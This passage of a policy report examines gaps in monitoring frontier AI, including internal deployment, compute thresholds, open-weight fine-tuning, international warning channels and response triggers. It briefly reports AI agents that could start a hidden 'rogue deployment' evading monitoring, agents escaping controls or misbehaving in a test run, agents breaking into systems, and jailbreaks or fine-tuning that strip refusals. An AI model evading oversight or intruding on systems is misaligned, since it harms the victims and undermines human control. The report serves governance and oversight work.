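- The company decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. If staff retrain it slightly every day for two months, its abilities could change a great deal without any single change that counts.

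The Illinois audit will add some outside checking of that state's summaries from 2028.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all. Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most models used internally, because a recital treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system for its own use. Even so, the Code of Practice requires its detailed reports only for models on the market, so the AI Office would mainly see a general description of safety procedures if a model stays inside the company.

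Outsiders can assess internal models if the companies agree. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. Because the assessment did not depend on a model's release, it could cover models that system cards would miss. However, METR let companies withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did so. A legal duty to undergo such assessments at fixed intervals would remove that option and is probably the best available remedy for this gap.

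### Models below the thresholds

Thresholds based on training computation assume that a more capable model needs more training, but better algorithms weaken this link every year. Suppose, for illustration, that they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and in three years it would take fewer than even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this trend the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through computing power.

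Developers can also reduce training deliberately. They can train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation, or give a model more computing power during use so that it reasons for longer or tries many solutions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training each technique saves.

| Technique | Saving in training computation |
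| --- | --- |
| Distillation and similar ways of reusing a model | Up to about 10 times |
| Enlarging an existing model instead of starting again | 20–76% |
| 100 to 1,000 times more computation at the time of use | About 100 times |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more at the time of use, for mathematics and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

These estimates are rough, because they come from experiments that were not designed to measure the savings. Suppose Heron took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A distilled model of similar ability might take 3 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold. A model that reasons for much longer might match Heron with only 3 × 10²⁴ training operations, which is below the EU's threshold too.

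The longer reasoning would make each answer 100 to 1,000 times as expensive to compute. That would be too expensive for a popular chatbot, but an attacker may need only one working exploit. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might not be able to use most of it effectively.

The same paper suggests a second, lower threshold, for example 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead adjust the count for reused models by a factor of up to ten. Either change would catch more dangerous models, but a threshold of 10²⁴ would also catch many harmless ones. In the EU, the Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, but officials first have to know that the model exists and what it can do.

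### Regulating by company

Another option is to regulate the company rather than the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) gives a sample rule that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion on AI research and development in a calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who wrote the paper, estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The proposed FRONTIER Act similarly uses tests based on spending and revenue.

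A covered company would report regularly on dangerous abilities in any of its models, including small and unreleased ones. Nobody would have to decide how much a model must change before it counts as new. The rules could also cover dangers that do not come from a single model, such as the theft of a secret training method, or dozens of small models working together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

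A developer might try to escape such a rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. In other industries, courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt would be easy to notice.

Dangerous abilities that spread to smaller companies are harder to deal with. A developer that spent $100 million distilling other companies' models would be far below the sample threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for risky models behind the frontier. A law could add a second trigger based on what a model can do, but they warn this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Government testing would reduce that problem because officials could look for those abilities themselves.

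### Open-weight models and modified copies

Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months, but the difference between the two estimates is too small to show that the gap is growing. The lag is longer for cyber skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the leading open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

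This lag lets a government use reports on closed models to estimate when open ones will become dangerous. If the lag holds, an open-weight model with the Critical-level cyber skills of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, would appear in March or April 2027. The projection is rough, because a lag measured on a broad index may not apply to the most advanced skills. A cyber-defence agency could still use it to plan, but only because OpenAI disclosed its assessment.

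An audit of an open-weight model's safeguards applies only to the released version. A user can fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of data) to stop refusing dangerous requests or to learn more about pathogens, and then run it where the developer cannot monitor it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The altered file would have a different cryptographic fingerprint, but this would reveal the change only if somebody checked it. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

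Auditors should therefore test what a determined user could turn the model into. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one for biological and cyber tasks and judged that it still did not reach the company's High capability level. Such a test can miss methods developed later, but it is much more informative than counting how often the original model refuses.

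Governments can also test foreign open-weight models without the developer's help. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. AI agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.

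Testers get better access to a model they can download than many auditors get to a closed one. They can examine its internals and fine-tune it, and the developer can't see their questions or reroute their requests. The US government had an interest in finding faults in a Chinese competitor, but any other government could download the same files and repeat the tests. The main limitation is that testing can start only after release, when potential attackers have the model too. Testers also can't learn anything from the files about the developer's unreleased models.

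### Military and intelligence projects

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty, excludes national defence and lets its members exempt activities that protect national security. China's exemption for AI that is not offered to the public would also cover a secret military model. In California, developers can redact their published safety documents to protect American national security.

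Developers can also supply government agencies with a different version of a commercial model. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. These models refuse less often when working with classified information, so an audit of the public Claude's safeguards would not apply to them.

Outsiders don't know how large this gap is. In 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which suggests that it relied at least partly on commercial models. Where a military uses commercial models, tests of the public versions give foreign governments a rough idea of what the military versions can do. Foreign governments would learn much less about a model that a state trained from scratch, because they might observe budgets, chip purchases and large data centres but not the model's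 test results.

As a practical remedy, officials who have security clearance but don't work on the project could run the same tests as a company's auditor and report to a legislative committee. This could catch a badly controlled military model, though other countries would probably not hear about it.

### Developers outside any arrangement

The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that sell models in the EU, but a developer that stays out of the market can usually avoid them. Other governments can still follow such a developer's research papers, products and purchases of chips. Closed developers may also have useful records. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts to train their own models. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's records of these exchanges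 could show which skills the companies were trying to build.

Cloud companies could also be required to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, as banks must identify account holders. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that this is easier for long training runs than for everyday use, which consists of many small requests. The requirement would not cover developers that own their chips.

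### Does monitoring burden the wrong developers?

These gaps support a serious objection to the whole approach, which is that cooperative companies pay for audits and publish findings that competitors and prosecutors can use against them, while secretive developers avoid both. Ansari's review of 20 methods for overseeing AI at the time of use gives this objection some support. Fifteen of the methods rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

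However, models from cooperative companies can also be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both work with outside evaluators, and both had models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The most capable known models still come from a few developers, so rules for those companies cover much of the current risk.

Monitoring the leading companies also helps governments anticipate what other developers' models will be able to do, because open-weight developers have been reaching similar abilities four to seven months later. Governments would lose this warning if a secret project took the lead, or if the leading companies stopped reporting on their best internal models. Four to seven months is too little time to pass most laws, but it is enough for a hospital or power company to repair many of the flaws it already knows about.

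## How do findings reach governments abroad, and what follows a warning?

A hospital or power company can use those months only if the warning reaches its country. No international body has the job of collecting test results and incident reports on frontier models and passing them to governments. Governments rely on several channels that each do part of this job, and on direct messages from developers, such as OpenAI's email to Australia.

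| Channel | What it carries | Who receives it | Main limit for early warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Shared test methods and results of joint tests | Member governments' institutes; the public, if the members publish | Members choose what to share |
| Hiroshima Process reports, run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | Companies' answers to a common questionnaire on managing risk | Anyone | Companies describe their practices and need not give test results for each model |
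| International AI Safety Report | Scientists' review of the evidence on capabilities and risks | Governments and the public | Full editions come about once a year |
| UN scientific panel on AI | An annual report by 40 scientists | All UN members | It covers only non-military AI and may not prescribe policy |
| US–China incident channel | Messages about AI incidents | The two governments | Other countries are left out |

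The network is the closest of these to a system for sharing test results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, listed ten founding members in its mission statement. They were the European Commission and institutes from nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The members planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and including more countries. They also planned to share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves a member free to withhold a finding that a model is dangerous.

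The Safety Report and the UN panel help governments agree on the science, but they are slow. A finding published one month after an annual edition won't appear until the next one, 11 months later. If time horizons double every four months, they grow almost sevenfold in that time. The Safety Report has also had shorter updates between editions, which reduce the delay.

The United States announced its channel with China on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to Axios, the two governments also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and planned another exchange by November. It is unclear what counts as an incident or how quickly one side must tell the other. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government, and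 a quick message could explain what had happened. A third country whose bank was hit would need its own arrangement.

### A joint test in ten languages

Singapore's institute led the network's second joint exercise in early 2025, with participants from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. They described the work in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

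The participants tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both another AI model and people who knew the languages judged the answers.

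The safeguards' strength varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so an institute that relied on an AI judge alone could have reported a difference between languages that came partly from the judge. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers and more testing of the judge's prompts.

This is useful to a government whose citizens use models in Telugu, but it gives no warning of new dangerous abilities. A third exercise, later in 2025, came closer by testing AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, but its participants concentrated on problems with the test methods and did not set out to judge what the models could do.

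Work on methods can still make a later warning more credible. Suppose Britain's institute finds that Heron exploits 40 of 100 flawed programs and Japan's finds that it exploits 55. If the two institutes have never worked together, each may suspect the other of a mistake, but if they have run the same test before, they can compare token limits and tools and perhaps discover within a day that Japan's institute gave the model more attempts.

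### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders organised by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, asked for something more ambitious. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
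- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request is the most relevant to early warning, because none of the existing channels requires governments to meet when a model becomes dangerous. The leaders did not specify who would set the thresholds, who would measure the models, or what governments could decide at the meeting.

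At launch, the statement had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also signed. The statement appeared two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the statement did not commit the two governments with the most power over them.

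The statement is a political appeal with no legal force. It also doesn't call for slowing AI development, according to DCNews' summary of Politico's reporting, *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Stubb told Politico he would prefer an agency like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN's involvement. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take it up, since both groups are more focused than the UN.

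### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks later, companies joined governments in signing a longer text. French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants on 9 November, some by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that they included the US Treasury Secretary, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and representatives of the UN and the OECD.

The full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency calls the Paris Call, is on Government.nl. Its promises are stronger on some topics than on others.

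| Topic | What the signatories promise | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing models and managing risks, building on existing ones | When it will be ready and who will write it |
| Publication | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and a public repository | Who decides that a finding is sensitive |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | When, to whom and in how much detail |
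| Outside evaluators | Developers will support them "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Whether a developer can refuse |
| Shutdown | Developers will build mechanisms to stop models they control, including in training and internal use | Who can order a shutdown |
| Incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of common categories and timely sharing | Any deadline, definition or recipient |
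| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | Whether they can protect someone employed abroad |

An official comparing two companies' system cards must first work out how each company presented its results. The standard format would remove that step. It would help less with the most dangerous findings, because those are the most likely to count as sensitive. The shutdown promise is broader than many existing rules because it covers models still in training, but it cannot cover downloaded copies of open-weight models.

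The part on incidents is the most important for foreign governments and the most carefully worded. It describes rapid alerts as "essential" and covers "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as serious cyber and control incidents. That would include the near miss at OpenAI on 27 June, before the Hugging Face attack. It also covers sharing from companies to governments, between governments and between companies. But the signatories agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. OpenAI took 29 days to report the breach at Medicare after finding it, and a company that did the same under this text could argue that it had kept every promise.

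The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), last updated on the evening of 9 November, names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list from the next morning adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face. The Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, appear only on the Canadian list. Neither government explains Sakana AI's absence from the Dutch list.

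The Élysée and Dutch copies of *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results", but the Canadian copy does not. Canada may have published an earlier draft.

The American government had not signed the declaration when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* covered the launch, although the US Treasury Secretary was in Paris. Neither had the Chinese government, Google or Meta. xAI is not listed as either a signatory or a non-signatory. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

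Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the September statement and the November declaration. Australia signed only the first. If another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian agency's system, Australia would be relying on the Paris text's wording about timely sharing. OpenAI has endorsed that wording, but Australia has not signed the text and nobody can enforce it.

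Critics focused on this lack of enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak to compel compliance. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's contents but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

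The criticism is right about what the text can compel, but a voluntary declaration can still lead to a working system if the signatories use it to settle practical details, such as a shared incident form and a phone number that someone answers at night. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. A shared form would allow that. The next chance to agree on one is Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI to be near the top of the agenda.

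### Turning reports into a horizon scan

Even if a small country received everything these channels carry, it would still have to notice the few findings that affect it. A horizon-scanning team can do this in four steps.

Officials should choose indicators before they read the latest reports. Otherwise they will tend to pick whatever alarmed them most, and they may keep raising the threshold as models pass each test. The team should write down each indicator, its source, the level that prompts a closer look and the person to be told.

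| Indicator | Source | Level that prompts a closer look | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on a simulated company network | UK AI Security Institute | Any model completes the whole attack | Head of the cyber-defence agency |
| The same attack by an open-weight model | The country's own testers | One success in ten attempts | The same person, and hospital and power regulators |
| AI agents escaping controls | Developers' incident reports | Two similar incidents in a quarter | National security adviser |
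| AI's share of work at AI developers | Developers' and evaluators' reports | People review fewer than half of training changes | Science minister |

The levels are only examples, but the first indicator would have triggered a real warning in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. Based on how far open-weight models usually lag in cyber skills, the team could have predicted that one would complete the same attack around October or November.

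The team should check where each report got its evidence. If a newspaper, a ministry briefing and an expert review all cite the same system card, the country has only one source. Agreement between a government test, a victim's logs and a developer's report is stronger evidence, because they are less likely to share a mistake.

Specialists should each write down a judgement before they discuss the evidence, so that the most senior or confident person doesn't set everyone's answer. The team should then report the range. If five experts put the chance of a successful attack on a hospital within a year at 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 60%, the average of 20% hides the fact that one of them may know something the others do not.

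A named official, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should have to acknowledge each warning and record what they decided. This would help avoid delays like those that followed OpenAI's email about Medicare, and the record would let others find out later whether the warning was wrong or the official ignored it.

### Canaries

Choosing the indicators is the hardest of these steps. By the time a model can carry out a whole attack, it may be too late to prepare, so a government also needs earlier signs. *Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, presents a method for finding them. The name refers to the canaries that miners once took underground because the birds would fall ill from poisonous gas before the miners did.

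The method starts with a very important future event. Experts list the milestones they think AI must reach first. Together they draw a graph, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would make the second more likely. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because reaching it could make several others more likely.

Suppose the event is an AI agent breaking into a well-defended company and staying there unnoticed. The experts might agree on these connections:

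| Milestone | Makes these more likely | Outgoing arrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping track of a very long task | Recovering from mistakes, moving through a network, avoiding alarms | 3 |
| Recovering from mistakes | Moving through a network | 1 |
| Finding unknown software flaws | Moving through a network | 1 |
| Moving through a network | The event | 1 |
| Avoiding alarms | The event | 1 |

The ability to keep track of a long task is the early warning sign here. It leads to the event by three routes: recovering from mistakes, moving around the network directly and avoiding alarms. It sounds less alarming than the ability to find unknown flaws, and a team that looked only for hacking skills would probably ignore it. Testers could now be asked to measure it separately, using harmless tasks that any government could share openly.

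A canary warrants a closer look but does not prove that the event is near. The ability to keep track of long tasks, for example, would also make a model better at accounting. If the model still cannot find software flaws or avoid setting off alarms, the cyber-defence agency has time to prepare.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with two events, harm from language models and the arrival of AI with very broad human-level abilities. For the second, they drew on interviews with 25 experts about the limits of deep learning, the technique behind current models. Two of the most connected milestones were flexible memory, which is the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations, and symbol-like representations.

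Five years later, researchers could still argue about whether today's models have flexible memory, because the phrase doesn't specify a test. A canary is useful to an official only if someone has decided in advance which result would count. The graph can also miss a route by which a model may reach the same ability, because experts in 2021 could list only the routes they had thought of. A team should therefore redraw the graph regularly and keep at least one indicator of the final event itself, such as successful attacks on a realistic network.

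Cremer and Whittlestone also wanted early warnings to give the public time to influence a technology before its effects became hard to reverse. This requires governments to publish the canaries they watch, at least in general terms, and to let people outside the AI industry help choose which events matter.

### Why one alarm needs confirmation

Even a good test produces many false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 new models are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, the results would be:

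| | Dangerous models | Other models | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test raises an alarm | 4.5 | 4.75 | 9.25 |
| Test raises no alarm | 0.5 | 90.25 | 90.75 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The chance that an alarm is true is 4.5/9.25, or about 49%, even though the test is right at least 90% of the time for both groups. There are 19 harmless models for every dangerous one, so the small error rate among harmless models produces about as many alarms as the high detection rate among dangerous ones.

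The chance that an alarm is true depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If 1 in 100 models were dangerous, about 15% of alarms would be true. If 20 in 100 were, 82% would be. An alarm about the newest model from a leading developer is therefore more credible than the same alarm about a small company's chatbot.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Suppose it has the same error rates. Of the 4.5 dangerous models already flagged, it flags 4.05 again. Of the 4.75 others, it flags only about 0.24. The chance that a double alarm is true is

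4.05 / (4.05 + 0.24) ≈ 94%

Two tests that use the same questions or the same automatic judge often make the same mistakes. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 2.4 harmless models would fail both, and an alarm from both tests would be correct only 63% of the time. A government therefore has good reason to ask a different institute to confirm a finding with its own test.

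Waiting for a second test to confirm the first also delays action and causes officials to miss more of the dangerous models. One test misses 10% of them. If officials act only after two alarms, they miss 19%, because either test can miss the danger. A government can avoid most of these problems by taking a modest precaution after the first alarm and saving more burdensome measures for the second.

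### What a government can do

A government's response to a warning depends partly on where the developer is. Australia can protect its own hospitals immediately, but it cannot order an American company to stop training a model.

| Response | What it achieves | Main cost or risk | What a foreign government can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retest | Shows whether the alarm was a mistake | Takes days or weeks, and the second test may share the first one's faults | Test a released model, or ask another institute to test an unreleased one |
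| Consult privately | Brings out details that nobody would publish | The developer may play down the danger | Contact the developer and its home government |
| Add safeguards | Reduces harm while the facts are unclear | Blocks some legitimate uses | Repair its own systems and ask the developer to restrict risky functions |
| Convene states | Lets governments compare evidence and coordinate | Leaks, delay and political bargaining | Request a meeting |
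| Delay release | Prevents wide use of a dangerous model | Large losses if the alarm is false, and internal use may continue | Restrict sales in its own market, if its law allows |

Private consultation works best early on. A developer is more likely to admit that it is unsure about a result if the press will not report the conversation. But officials should set an end date for the consultation, because a company can use the meetings to postpone a decision until the model is on sale.

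A simple calculation can help officials choose among the stronger measures. A response is worthwhile when

p × a × L > C

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, a is the share of the harm that the response prevents, L is the expected harm from a dangerous model and C is the cost of the response.

Suppose the harm, L, would be $1 billion, and p is the probability that it occurs. Extra safeguards cost $20 million and prevent 40% of the harm, so they are worthwhile if p is above 5%. Delaying release costs $300 million and prevents 90%. Delay therefore costs $280 million more than safeguards and prevents a further 50% of the harm, so it is the better choice only if p is above 56%. Officials should choose safeguards after one alarm, when p is 49%, and delay after two independent alarms, when p is 94%.

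Officials will not know these numbers precisely, and the harm from a model that could kill many people is hard to express in dollars. A larger L lowers both limits. If the expected harm were $10 billion, delay would be the better choice at any probability above 5.6%, and a single alarm would be more than enough to justify it. The calculation is most useful for showing what people disagree about. Two ministers who argue over a delay may agree on the test result but disagree widely about how large the harm would be.

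### Automatic triggers or discretion

Governments could decide in advance that a certain result always leads to a certain response. Technology columnist Parmy Olson made a modest version of this argument after the February 2025 Paris AI summit, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*. Olson wanted clearer capability thresholds that would trigger further audits.

Automatic triggers prevent officials and companies from delaying action when they have reasons to wait. A minister may not want to upset an ally or a large investor, and a developer's staff may persuade themselves that a strange result is harmless. OpenAI's staff had discretion when an alert showed agents misbehaving on 27 June, and they let the test continue. A rule that stopped every such run would have been very valuable that day, though annoying on most others. Developers can also plan for a known rule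 more easily than for a minister's unpredictable decisions.

The main objection to automatic triggers is that test scores are not reliable enough. For example, if a rule delayed any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, the decision on GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how METR counted cheating. A fixed trigger also gives developers a reason to stop just below it or to test less thoroughly. Discretion lets officials consider evidence that nobody foresaw, such as an engineer's warning that a low score came from broken tools.

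The International Health Regulations, a treaty on disease outbreaks, combine a fixed rule with judgement. A government answers four questions about an outbreak, including whether it is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of making the assessment. The organisation's director-general then judges whether to declare an international emergency, after consulting a committee of experts. In January 2020 the committee was divided at its first meeting on the new coronavirus, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later.

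The same division would suit AI, because notification and retesting impose so little burden that they would be acceptable even if about half the alarms were false. A test result that crosses a threshold could automatically require the developer to inform its government within a day, and the government to inform a fixed list of other governments and order a second test. Temporary safeguards could also start automatically, with an end date so that a false alarm would not restrict a model for months.

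People should still decide whether to delay a release, because a single alarm is often wrong. They would need a deadline, perhaps two weeks, and would have to explain in writing any choice to do nothing. Otherwise they could keep putting off the decision. An automatic meeting of states, as the September signatories suggested, would fit this arrangement if governments agreed beforehand which tests count and who attends. The United States and China would both have to attend, and neither has yet signed a call for such a meeting.
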